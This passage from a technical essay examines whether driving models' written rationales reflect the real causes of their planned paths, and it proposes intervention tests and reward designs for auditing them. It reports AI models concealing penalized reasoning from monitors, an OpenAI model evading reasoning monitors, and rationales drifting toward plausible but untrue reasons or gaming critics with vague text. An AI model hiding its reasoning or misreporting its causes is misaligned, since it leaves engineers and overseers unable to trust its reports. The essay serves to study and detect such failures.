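For driving, "aligned", "in conflict" and "orthogonal" can have fairly exact meanings. Let $R_c(c)$ be the text reward for a rationale $c$, and let $V(c)$ be the average reward for the paths the model plans after writing it. The text reward is aligned if $R_c$ and $V$ rank rationales in the same order, and in conflict if they rank them in opposite orders. It is orthogonal if $V$ is the same for every rationale, so the model can write whatever raises $R_c$ without changing how well it drives on average.

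An invented example shows why conflict is a problem. Two rationales at the junction lead the model to stop in slightly different ways. After "stop for the light", it brakes early and gently and earns 2 points for its path, while after "stop for the van", it brakes later and earns 1. The reference names the van, so the critic gives 5 points to the van rationale and 3 to the light rationale.

| Rationale | Path | Total reward |
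|---|---|---|
| stop for the light | early braking | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| stop for the van | late braking | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| stop for the van | early braking | 5 + 2 = 7 |

A model earns the highest total reward by writing about the van while driving as it did when it reasoned about the light. Training therefore rewards separating the path from the text. The consistency reward doesn't prevent this, because in all three outputs the text describes a stop and the planned path includes one.

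Whether NVIDIA's critic is aligned, orthogonal or in conflict depends on the model and the scene. It is aligned when it makes the model mention something the planner needs, such as barriers at a construction site. It is orthogonal when the text doesn't affect the planner, which seems common. It is in conflict only when the planner uses the text and drives better after a rationale that differs from the reference. NVIDIA's critic-only run had mixed effects on driving, which could be because the reward was nearly orthogonal or because it was aligned in some scenes and in conflict in others.

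When the driving reward and the critic's reward are orthogonal, there is little risk of hidden reasoning, because the driving reward gives the model no incentive to keep a thought that the critic penalizes. But the critic then fully controls the text, so training can bring the text as close to the reference as the critic requires without changing what causes the driving.

The consistency reward is mostly aligned with good driving. Stating the manoeuvre that the model plans doesn't make planning harder, and adding this reward improved the paths. The reward could conflict with good driving in the rare case where the best manoeuvre isn't on NVIDIA's closed list, because a rationale without a recognizable manoeuvre gets 0 however accurate it is.

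The trajectory score and the AlpaGym reward do not grade the text, so the three categories don't apply to them. They can affect rationales only through the two routes described above. But both the score and the reward can be misspecified, and misspecification made the reasoning uninformative in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

### How driving differs

Baker and colleagues' monitor penalized evidence of hacking, so any chain of thought without that evidence was acceptable. NVIDIA's critic compares a rationale with one reference text and gives low marks to rationales that are vague or unrelated. Reinforcement learning against the critic should therefore make rationales more alike, and it is unlikely to shrink them to short phrases. A fixed reference also gives the model a specific reason to write in place of its true one, so at the junction it only has to write "van" where it used to write "light".

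A driving model also needs written reasoning less than a language model does. Baker and colleagues suggest that complex hacks are harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, so a model that needs its chain of thought can't remove the evidence as easily. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning. There are signs that this is happening. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version is better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

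Driving models may have lacked this protection from the start. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the text is optional on ordinary roads, though it may matter more in difficult scenes. If a planner depended on text such as "construction barriers, move right" to choose a path, a false rationale would lead to a bad path, and the driving reward would discourage it.

The graders also differ in what they penalise. In the programming experiments, the monitor looked for the plan to hack, which was the real cause of the bad behaviour. Driving critics seldom see a rationale that states the real cause. Suppose a car stops because its own speed has been falling. The critic would mark down a rationale that said so, but the model would hardly ever write one, because its training examples never did. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 and training samples eight outputs in each of 10,000 scenes, the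 critic will see about eight such rationales in the whole run, too few for it to do much to remove them.

The critic would be more likely to penalize some other truthful rationales. Suppose the model misses a red light, stops for the van, and writes "the van is braking; no traffic light detected". The critic, given an image that shows the red light, would probably lower the mark. Training could then raise the mark by teaching the model either to detect the light or to stop reporting that it found none. In the second case, the car would still be unable to see the light, and an engineer would lose the warning. This is the closest driving equivalent to what happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment, although NVIDIA's structured labels probably make such reports rare too.

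The amount of pressure is harder to compare. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, if the text accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in rewards, training on $N$ outputs changes the text about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ outputs whose reward depends on the text alone. In OpenAI's accident, the graders' scores changed too little for the company to measure. But when two driving outputs have the same trajectory, the critic's mark can be the only difference between their rewards. Each output can therefore put thousands of times more pressure on a driving rationale than on the text in OpenAI's accident.

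But Redwood Research points out that language-model training runs are so large that even a tiny share of one may exceed the total in most research experiments. NVIDIA has not published enough about its recent runs to allow a comparison. Its small-model ablation shows only that the training in that experiment was enough to change the text measurably.

Averages like these can hide changes in rare sentences. In OpenAI's experiments, grading a model's reasoning had little effect on several properties of that reasoning. Nearly all the experiments used more graded samples than any affected model had received. Redwood Research found this evidence fairly convincing for those properties but argued that others may change faster. For example, a model might stop mentioning a troubling goal that it used to mention once in a thousand cases, without any change in its overall monitorability score. A driving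 model could likewise stop writing a rare sentence such as "No traffic light detected" while the average mark for its rationales improved.

Most of the pressure on driving rationales probably comes before reinforcement learning, from supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model on every word of every example. Baker and colleagues said in 2025 that the effect of supervised fine-tuning on monitorability was unclear. A reader of Redwood Research's review suggested that fine-tuning on reasoning might teach a model to make its reasoning look nice, even if it would otherwise have written about its misaligned goals. The reader guessed that this would not matter much if the fine-tuning came first, presumably because later training could change the reasoning again. This is less reassuring for driving models, because their later training tends to reward the same style that the examples taught.

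### Three ways a rationale can fail

An uninformative rationale can arise in three ways, and a single test of the finished model can't always distinguish them. An engineer needs to run intervention tests on the model both after imitation learning and after reinforcement learning to find out which causes actually affect how the car drives.

**The rationales never carried information.** In this case, the model learned to describe scenes as annotators do, but its path depended on something else. People who read the imitation-trained model's rationales would then predict its behaviour in changed scenes no better than people who saw only the scene and the manoeuvre, and reinforcement learning would make little difference to their predictions. This is the most likely failure in driving, because imitation does not reward faithfulness and the ego history is an easy cue for the path. It also has the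 best evidence, although Song and colleagues' test covered one model on mostly ordinary roads, and a model trained on difficult scenes may do better.

**The text drifted towards the reference story.** In this case, the imitation-trained model sometimes gives the true cause, for instance by naming the light in half of the stops that the light causes. After training with the critic, it nearly always names the van, although editing the light still changes the path and removing the van does not. The critic does not penalize mentions of the light in themselves, so training the same starting model with references that name the light should move the text towards the light instead. Such drift seems likely wherever a critic rewards agreement with a reference, and NVIDIA's critic-only run showed part of it. NVIDIA did not report whether the causes given in the text became less accurate, which would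 be the more serious form of drift.

**It conceals a penalized cause.** The imitation-trained model mentions something that the grader penalizes, such as its failure to find a traffic light. After training with the text reward, the model no longer mentions the failure, but intervention tests show that it remains. A comparison model trained without the text reward still mentions it. The mention would disappear even with different reference texts, as long as the grader still penalized it. Baker and colleagues found this pattern in programming. NVIDIA's ablation provides no example in driving, but it could hardly have done so because it did not track such mentions. For now, concealment seems the least likely of the three in driving, since models trained on annotators' explanations rarely mention failures of their own. It would become more likely if developers taught models to report their perception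 failures and then used a grader that marked those reports as mistakes.

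## Testing whether a rationale reports what moved the car

Telling these failures apart takes several tests. It makes sense for an auditor to start with tests that need only the model's recorded outputs, then move on to tests that change its inputs.

| Test | Bad result | What a bad result proves | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the named objects against the scene | an object is not there | the rationale misdescribes the road | whether a real object affected the path |
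| Compare the stated manoeuvre with the path | they differ | the text is a wrong forecast | whether the stated reason is right |
| Remove or replace the rationale | the path stays the same | the planner did not need those words | whether the reason mattered, or only the stated manoeuvre |
| Remove the named object | the path stays the same | the manoeuvre did not depend on that object alone | whether other things mattered too |
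| Change the ego history | the path changes and the text does not | the car's own motion affected the path, and the rationale leaves this out | whether objects in the scene mattered |

Replacing the rationale shows whether the planner uses the text, but not whether the text is true. The explainer attached to policy A never influenced the controls, yet "because the light is red" was true of every stop the policy made. To find out whether a reason is true, an auditor has to change what the rationale mentions, or something it omits.

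### Checking the text against the road and the path

Raters for *Drive the Thoughts* judged whether each of 150 Alpamayo 1.5 rationales fitted the scene, prescribed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. Of these, 100 passed all three tests, and 43 of the 50 that failed misdescribed the scene. Rationales about following the car ahead passed more often (40 of 52) than those about lane changes (16 of 42). The sample was chosen for variety, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

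A language model that compares the stated manoeuvre with the path can make errors if it receives only the path's coordinates. On a left-hand bend, a car that keeps its lane also moves left, which the model can mistake for a lane change. *Drive the Thoughts* therefore also gives its judge the path's position relative to the lane.

In the best-known outside test of Alpamayo-R1, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran the model three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random seed. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* reports that the model's reasoning matched the scene 42.5% of the time and that the average consistency between its reasoning and action was 48.3%.

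The 42.5% is the mean of two quite different scores, 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. A program searched each rationale for keywords and compared the objects it found with automatic labels for cars, people, trailers and trams. The object score was

$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{\text{objects both named and present}}{\text{objects named, or present and nearby}}.$$

Suppose the rationale at the junction names only the braking van, while a pedestrian stands on the pavement ten metres to the side. The rationale scores 1/2 because it omits the pedestrian, who has nothing to do with the stop. NVIDIA's labels deliberately leave out objects that did not affect the decision, so a model that learned from them well would lose points here. A rationale that names the red light can't earn credit for it, because the labels used for scoring don't include traffic lights.

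Mayumu and colleagues also report 94 cases in which the rationale missed a pedestrian, meaning that the text didn't mention a person within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to the side. Some of these may be dangerous failures of perception, but the path may still have taken the person into account.

The action checks used fixed thresholds. A stated stop passed only if the planned speed ended below half a metre per second, and 37.9% of stated stops failed. Some of those failures could be gentle stops that were unfinished when the six-second plan ended. For example, a car doing 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 3 metres per second after six seconds. The consistency figure is also hard to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues put 53.3% of the 300 outputs in a low-consistency group but count only 78 mismatches, about a quarter of all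 outputs. The rest of the group may be outputs in which the program found no clear action to compare.

Despite these problems, the study is decent evidence that the text does not reliably predict braking. In fifty of the mismatches, the rationale described slowing or stopping but the path continued. The study is much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a rationale can match both the scene and the path without naming the true cause.

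### Replacing the rationale

Song and colleagues built their dataset, DriveMind, for this kind of test. Each example stores the camera images, the ego history, the current speed, the navigation goal, the rationale and the path in separate blocks, so the researchers could remove or swap one block at a time. They tested on up to 200 scenes from each of 14 types.

In one test, the trained model wrote its rationale, but the driving decision at the end was replaced with an incompatible one from another scene before the model generated the path. The closed-loop score was 92.17, compared with 92.38 when the model kept its own decision. This difference is about as small as the one between the models trained with and without rationales.

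These scores are fairly coarse. None of the eight measures behind the closed-loop score covers red lights, so a car that crossed on red without hitting anything would lose no points. The open-loop score allows an average error of up to eight metres. The scores could therefore miss a small response to the swapped decision, but they should reflect a large one. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second braked at 3 metres per second squared in response to a swapped decision, it would be 13.5 metres short of its original endpoint after three seconds. It seems safe to conclude that the model mostly ignored the swapped decisions.

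Chembu and colleagues tried more extreme replacements in a single scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five rationales: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. A planner that uses the rationale should produce five visibly different paths. Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path each time, even after they masked the cameras and the ego history. OpenREAD, another driving model, also didn't use the text while it had camera images. Its paths began to diverge once the images were removed, and diverged further without the ego history.

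OpenREAD's text can evidently reach the planner, but the planner hardly uses it when better evidence is available. This result comes from one scene, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Manalu and colleagues' larger test found at least one model whose text had a noticeable influence.

A planner that ignores a planted rationale might also be correcting an obvious mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) disrupted the reasoning of language models in seven ways on maths, science and logic problems, and found that the models usually recovered. This doesn't show that those models never use their reasoning. Similarly, a driving model that receives "the light has turned red" with a picture of a green light can correctly ignore the text because the picture contradicts it.

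A fairer test would use a replacement rationale that the images don't contradict. At the junction with the red light and the braking van, an auditor could replace "stop for the van" with "stop for the light". If the model brakes the same way, changing the reason in the text had no effect on its braking. If she instead uses "keep driving" and the path changes, she learns that the stated manoeuvre affects the path, but not whether the stated reason does.

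### Removing the named object

Damaging the images at random is easier than removing an object, but it gives weaker evidence about any particular reason. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of their area. In 83.4% of 265 runs, both the rationale and the path changed, and they classify these runs as faithful. That label is too generous because the rationale also changed in 88 of the 100 clips when only the random seed did, so many of the paired changes could be chance. The 14.3% of runs in which the path changed but the text didn't are more useful, since anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change.

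A larger experiment tested the same model on 1,996 scenarios with eight disturbances: four levels of image noise, two extremes of lighting and two densities of fog. When the rationale changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A changed rationale is therefore a good warning that the plan has become unreliable. But fog can disturb the text and the path separately, so the fact that they change together doesn't show that one affects the other.

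*What Do They See?* (2026) describes a more targeted method called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. For each object detected in a scene, an image generator makes a copy of the picture with that object replaced by realistic background, a technique known as inpainting. Earlier studies blacked the object out, but a black rectangle on the road is unusual, and a model may brake for it. With a realistic fill, a change in the output is more likely to be a response to the missing object.

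Manalu and colleagues removed objects from scenes to test the rationale and the path together. In the cases they evaluated, the new rationale never treated the removed object as still present, but the path did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the new rationale described. The rationales therefore responded sensibly to the scene but were not a dependable account of the plan.

Removing only one object can also mislead the auditor. If she removes the van and the car still stops, it may now be stopping for the red light instead, so she needs to edit the light as well. The table shows what four invented policies would do with each combination of van and light.

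| Scene | Stops for lights only | Stops for vehicles only | Stops for either | Continues its own slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light, van | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| green light, van | drives on | stops | stops | stops |
| red light, no van | stops | drives on | stops | stops |
| green light, no van | drives on | drives on | drives on | stops |

All four policies behave identically in the original scene, but any two of them differ in at least one edited scene. For the policy that stops for either, the rationale "because the light is red" is true but incomplete. The policy in the last column never responds to an edit, which gives the auditor a reason to check the ego history.

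Real edits are harder to make than this table implies. An editor has to remove the van and its shadow from every frame of every camera, and the car's recorded slowing remains in the ego history even when nothing on the road explains it. An auditor can reduce this second problem by choosing a moment before the car starts to slow.

### Changing the ego history

Song and colleagues retrained their model with less and less information about the car's own motion. The closed-loop score fell to 87.93 when they removed the history, to 81.32 when they also removed the current speed, and to 79.19 when they removed the navigation goal as well.

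They interpret the fall as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts, which is only partly fair. The model receives images from a single moment, so without the history and speed it cannot directly tell how fast the car is going, and any planner would do worse. Better evidence for a shortcut is that their blind model, trained without images or rationales, scored as well as the full model. In scenes where the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the blind model scored 95.06 and the full model 95.27. The blind model could do this without knowing about the pedestrian because a car that has been standing still usually stays still for the next three seconds.

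To measure the reliance directly, Song and colleagues added a small false sideways speed to the model's input, a fraction $\delta$ of its speed $v$. Over $T$ seconds, simple extrapolation of the false speed would move the endpoint of the path by $\delta v T$. They divided the actual shift by this amount:

$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert p_i - \tilde p_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T},$$

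where $p_i$ is the original endpoint and $\tilde p_i$ the new one. For a car at 10 metres per second and $\delta = 0.1$, extrapolation over three seconds gives a shift of three metres. The ratio at this setting was 2.17, so such a car's endpoint would move about six and a half metres. In one of their examples the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians about. The rationale still called for it to stay where it was, while the planned path swerved sideways.

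Some response to a sideways speed is reasonable, because a car that is drifting will end up somewhere else. Overshooting by a factor of two isn't reasonable, but the unusual input could have caused it, so it may not show what controls the car in normal driving.

The history-inversion probe avoids much of this difficulty. Song and colleagues kept the current speed but mirrored the sideways part of the past positions, so a history of drifting left became one of drifting right. Their model then reversed the direction of its planned manoeuvre. In every output they inspected by hand, the rationale still described the road well and correctly justified, for example, a left turn, while the path went right. This is about the clearest evidence available that a driving rationale left out what determined the path.

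Song and colleagues also examined attention, the weights a network gives to earlier parts of its input when it generates the next token. While the model was writing the path, 27.0% of the last layer's attention went to the car's motion and navigation data, 19.4% to the rationale and 1.8% to the images. They take this as support for their view that the rationale is a by-product, although 19.4% is a large share for a by-product.

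These attention percentages can't establish whether the rationale influenced the planner. A long passage gets more attention than a short one simply because it has more tokens, and a heavily weighted token may have no effect on the output. Image information may also have reached the planner indirectly, through rationale tokens that drew on the images. Attention analysis is a reasonable way to choose what to edit, but evidence about causes comes from making the edit and checking whether the output changes.

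### Computing how informative a rationale is

An engineer can use the same edited scenes to put a number on informativeness, by comparing readers who see the rationale with readers who don't. Let $x$ be the original scene, $a$ the manoeuvre, $e$ a description of the edit and $c$ the rationale. If $\hat a$ is a reader's guess and $a'$ is what the model actually does in the edited scene, the informativeness score is

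$$I = P(\hat a = a' \mid x, a, e, c) \;-\; P(\hat a = a' \mid x, a, e).$$

In this example, the policy that stops only for vehicles is at the junction with the red light and the van. Ten readers in each group predict its action for each of four edits. The numbers of correct guesses are invented.

| Edit | Model's action | No rationale | "The van is braking; no traffic light detected" | "Because the light is red" |
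|---|---|---|---|---|
| light turns green | stops | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| van removed | drives on | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| both | drives on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| parked car at the kerb removed | stops | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Correct out of 40** | | **30** | **39** | **26** |

Readers are right 75% of the time without a rationale. The rationale about the van raises their accuracy to 97.5%, so its score is +22.5 points. The rationale about the light lowers their accuracy to 65%, so its score is −10 points.

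The rationale about the van adds nine correct guesses, eight of them on the edit that removes the van, where the model runs a red light. The other rationale loses four correct guesses, three of them on the edit that turns the light green. If the auditor had tested only the kerbside car and the empty green junction, both rationales would have scored zero. Auditors should therefore report scores for each kind of edit and include edits where readers tend to guess wrong. Even with 400 independent guesses per group and accuracy near 75%, the difference between groups has a standard error of about three points, so an improvement of one point could easily be due to chance.

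Mayumu and colleagues propose a nearly opposite formal criterion, under which a perfectly faithful rationale adds no information about the trajectory once the scene is known. They write this as $I(R;T \mid X) \approx 0$, where $R$ is the rationale, $T$ the trajectory and $X$ the input. They want the text to come from the scene rather than from the finished plan. But randomly chosen sentences would meet this criterion perfectly. A model that sometimes waits and sometimes overtakes in the same scene would fail it if its rationales reliably indicated which, even though those rationales would be very useful.

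### Causal answers and causal driving

An auditor who removes objects also needs some idea of which removals ought to matter. Chembu and colleagues provide this in CausalDriveBench by sorting what is visible into three groups:

- An **active** object is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction, such as a green light that lets it proceed.
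- A **dormant** object has no effect now but could acquire one within half a second through a single realistic change, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out.
- A **distractor** has no plausible effect, such as a van parked well off the route.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, proposed the groupings, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the scenes. Most corrections changed an object's group, often from cause to distractor. The final set has 7,285 questions, and an independent check of 365 found three errors. The labels describe what would have affected the recorded car's driving, but a driving model may react to a distractor, and a truthful rationale would then have to name it.

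Ten driving models and three general-purpose ones answered the questions. The best, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% right, where guessing would get 45.8%. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. Formatting could explain part of their shortfall, because answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

Chembu and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with the error of its planned paths. The correlation was −0.1, and they conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled". Thirteen models are few for such a claim, though. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, which is consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction. A comparison between models also doesn't show what happens inside one of them, since a model could answer the questions badly and still base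 its plan on its own text.

More direct evidence comes from 1,000 questions that also had a reference path for the changed situation. For example, a prompt might state that the light had turned red, and the model had to plan a path to match. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. The best model, WiseAD, made a suitable change in 48.7%. The pictures still showed the original scene, so the test measures whether a written statement can affect the planned path, not how the car would respond to an actual red light.

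Chembu and colleagues also suggest that the rewards used after fine-tuning affect causal accuracy. They compared three driving models with general-purpose relatives built on the same or a similar backbone:

| Driving model | What the reward scored | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | answers to driving questions, and the path | −2.3 points |
| RecogDrive | driving only, with the language part frozen | −8.7 points |
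| Alpamayo 1.5 | reasoning, its consistency with the path, and the path | −33.7 points |

Chembu and colleagues hypothesize that the consistency reward ties a model's reasoning to typical driving, so the model loses the ability to reason about unusual situations. This is possible, but the three models also differ in their data and in many other ways, and the researchers did not retrain any of them with a different reward. They took their description of Alpamayo's reward from the paper on Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version than the one they tested. The small loss for OpenREAD is unsurprising because its reward was for answering driving questions.

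OpenREAD's planner still ignored inserted rationales whenever it had camera images. A model can therefore give good causal answers without using them to drive.

### Why better driving is not enough

NVIDIA's results are the strongest evidence to set against these tests. In *Alpamayo-R1*, training with rationales made the model's paths clearly more accurate on difficult scenes. In the experiment with 1,996 scenarios, errors were about 12% lower when the model wrote a rationale than when it did not. NVIDIA now calls the model Alpamayo 1, and its page *Alpamayo 1* also cites simulations and tests in real vehicles.

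These gains are some evidence that rationales are useful, but rationales could improve a path in several ways without accurately reporting its causes.

Learning to write about construction barriers may simply help the network detect them, and this benefit would remain if text generation were turned off after training.

Writing a rationale before the plan can also help because each extra token gives the network another round of computation. A model that always wrote a rationale during training may also plan badly when forced to skip it. Manalu and colleagues found that the presence of text mattered more than its content for two models, which fits both effects. An auditor could check for them by giving the planner a rationale of the same length from a different scene.

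Finally, the planner may use only some of the rationale's content. If the word "stop" improves the path but the words "for the van" have no effect, the rationale helps the car drive but still gives an arbitrary reason. Editing the mention of the van can separate these possibilities, whereas comparing errors with and without rationales can't.

### Did plausibility pressure cause the disconnect?

Much of the evidence suggests that the text would not have affected the car's path even without training on human-style explanations, so that training may not be the cause.

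The ego history is the most obvious rival cause. Song and colleagues' blind model drove as well as the others without being trained on rationales, so the shortcut was available whatever the rationales said. They also gave the false sideways speed to GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned on driving. Its endpoint moved by 2.55 metres at $\delta = 0.1$, while its text still described a car going straight. GPT-4o had not been trained on DriveMind's rationales, although its general training had presumably rewarded other kinds of convincing text.

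Adding a reward for accurate description improved the model's text but barely changed the planner's response to the false speed. Song and colleagues rewarded their model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered in the scene, and it learned to mention more than 70% of them. The false speed then moved its endpoint by 5.77 metres, compared with 5.89 without this reward.

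Song and colleagues also tested whether the planner ignores the model's own text because it was trained only on reference rationales. They first trained the model to write rationales, then trained the planner on what the model had written. The resulting system still lost about 17 points in the closed-loop test when it had no information about the car's motion and route.

Architecture probably contributes, since the planner can use the scene or the ego history directly and doesn't need the text. But a separate path generator like Alpamayo's can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues' model wrote its text and path in one sequence, and the text didn't affect the path there either. Robot models have a similar problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests them with instructions that differ from what the picture suggests and finds that visual shortcuts can override the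 instruction, though the text in that case is an order from a person, not a rationale.

The way developers score models may also hide the problem or encourage it. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from the input to the driving model Impromptu-VLA. Its average distance from the recorded path grew by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, but its safety score fell by 14.6% in a simulator that stages likely collisions. In one scenario, the model slowed down for a stationary car in its way when it had images, but drove on without them. A developer who looked only at the distance from recorded paths would hardly have noticed that the images were missing.

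The simulator is an imperfect measure too. He and colleagues found that very blurred images lowered the safety score more than removing the images did, and the model crashed in 76.6% of runs even with clear images. Closed-loop testing is not enough by itself, since Song and colleagues' blind model did fine in their closed-loop test. A useful test seems to need events that the car's own motion doesn't predict.

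Plausibility pressure is still a good explanation for why the text is so convincing when the path depends on other things. Under this pressure, the model writes a sensible reason for a left turn while planning a right one. Without it, a model might produce obviously irrelevant rationales, and engineers would stop trusting them.

Separating these causes properly would take an experiment that varies only the source of the rationales. Song and colleagues came closest with a model that skipped supervised fine-tuning and developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples. Its closed-loop score fell from 84.51 to 55.44 when they trained it without the motion and navigation data, so it depended on those data at least as heavily as the model with reference rationales. But it also missed the fine-tuning on 50,000 recorded paths, which alone could account for the difference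 between the two models.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same scenes, paths and amount of text. One copy would learn from observers' explanations, another from explanations confirmed by editing the scene and checking how that model responds, and a third from observers' explanations shuffled among clips with the same manoeuvre. If the source of the explanations matters, the copy trained on confirmed explanations should score highest for informativeness. If the planner's shortcut is the main problem, all three copies should plan almost identically, and the copy trained on confirmed explanations should have learned to explain a stop by saying that the car was already slowing down.

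## Choosing training that keeps rationales informative

A developer who has to train a model now can't wait for that experiment, but she can change what the training rewards, what information the planner receives, and who sees which text. Each change has drawbacks, and a model can meet the new requirements without producing more informative rationales.

### Rewarding grounded and coherent reasoning

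Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving brings better rationales. They ran versions of Alpamayo 1.5 from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator compared both rationales with the camera image and judged whether the rationales differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared the two planned paths with the recorded one. Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer rationale, but it also reduced the error where both rationales were equally poor and where the annotator preferred the older one. They call the connection between driving and rationale quality inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes divided into six groups.

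They illustrate their distinction between functional and faithful reasoning with a fallen tree that blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear, then changes lanes. The text is functional if writing it led to a better manoeuvre. It is faithful only if the obstruction and the clear lane caused the lane change, so that removing the tree would make the car drive straight on.

Testing that for every training example would be expensive, so they trained a critic called Pinocchio to look for contradictions instead. Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification, a manoeuvre from a closed list and finally a path. Pinocchio estimates the probability $P_e$ that each of five links is consistent:

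- the image and the scene description
- the scene and the justification
- the justification and the stated manoeuvre
- the stated manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

The reward is the sum of the log probabilities of the five links, $\sum_e \log P_e$. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the reward is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the reward falls to about −5, so four good links can't make up for a bad one.

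Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 records in four equal groups. One group held explanations that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives, and another held the driving model's own outputs. The researchers introduced errors into the other two, either by swapping a field between records or by having Gemini rewrite a field. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 records that four people also labelled, its labels matched the majority's in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent links) of 78 to 94%.

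The researchers trained the driving model on about 100,000 American scenes, rewarding it for path accuracy, Pinocchio's score and correct formatting. The table shows results on about 20,000 German scenes, with Gemini judging consistency.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Path error (m) | All links consistent | Description fits image | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
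| path accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| agreement with a reference rationale | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between Pinocchio and the two rows above it. On American scenes, the gains were 2 and 17 points. The path error was only about 4% larger than with training on path accuracy alone.

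The 18-point gain is large enough to take seriously. The 4-point gain is less convincing because Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores, which gave Pinocchio an advantage. The competing grader, a version of NVIDIA's critic that also received the paths, was not trained on Gemini's labels but still did better on whether the description fitted the image.

To test rare events, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist, into the front camera image of 66 scenes, and then to judge whether the model's text and path responded. Both responded appropriately and consistently in 7.6% of scenes for the Pinocchio model and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The path alone responded in 21 scenes with Pinocchio,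 16 with path-only training and about 10 with Alpamayo 1.5. This is somewhat better evidence, though Alpamayo is a different model with different training. The researchers describe the results as a directional signal and stress how low all the scores are.

A learned critic partly restores the pressure toward plausible rationales. At the junction with a red light and a braking van, NVIDIA's critic would give policy A's truthful "because the light is red" a lower score if the reference named the van. Pinocchio has no reference, so it would probably accept both explanations, since the light and the van are both in the image and both justify the stop. It would therefore not remove the truthful explanation, which is an improvement, but it would not remove the false one either, because a rationale can be consistent throughout without being faithful.

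The easiest way to game this critic is to write vague text. Under Gemini's labelling instructions, a justification counts as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about the car's movement. A model could raise its score by writing "proceed with care in this traffic", the kind of explanation that NVIDIA designed its labels to exclude. The fine-tuning labels also restrict what the text can say. Gemini could see the recorded path when it wrote them, but it was instructed to justify the manoeuvre from the static scene and the car's objective, so no label could say that the car stopped because it had already been slowing down.

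Pinocchio is probably most useful as a filter that rejects invented objects and paths that contradict the text. A developer who uses it should also track how specific the justifications remain.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

She could instead reward a rationale for helping a reader predict what the model will do in an edited scene. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two measures for this. An explanation is precise if readers' predictions from it match the model's behaviour on new inputs, and general if it lets them make predictions for many different inputs. Readers may also answer that they can't tell.

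To turn this into a reward for driving, the developer edits a scene $x$ in $m$ ways and records the model's action $a'_j$ in each edited scene $x'_j$. A separate language model $g$, the reader, gets the original scene, the rationale $c$ and the original action $a$, and predicts each new action. The reward is the share of correct predictions:

$$r_{\text{pred}}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x, c, a, x'_j) = a'_j\big].$$

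In clips with a red light and a stopped car, policy A stops for the light and policy B stops for the car. One edit turns the light green, and another removes the car. In this example, the reader takes each rationale literally.

| Policy | Rationale | Prediction for green light | Prediction without the car | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "the light is red" | drives on (right) | stops (right) | 1 |
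| A | "the car ahead has stopped" | stops (wrong) | drives on (wrong) | 0 |
| B | "the light is red" | drives on (wrong) | stops (wrong) | 0 |
| B | "the car ahead has stopped" | stops (right) | drives on (right) | 1 |

If the model samples each sentence once, the sentence about the light has an advantage of +0.5 under policy A and −0.5 under policy B. An imitation loss would score the sentence the same for both policies. A real reader would also expect sensible driving and take the rationale less literally, so the differences would be smaller.

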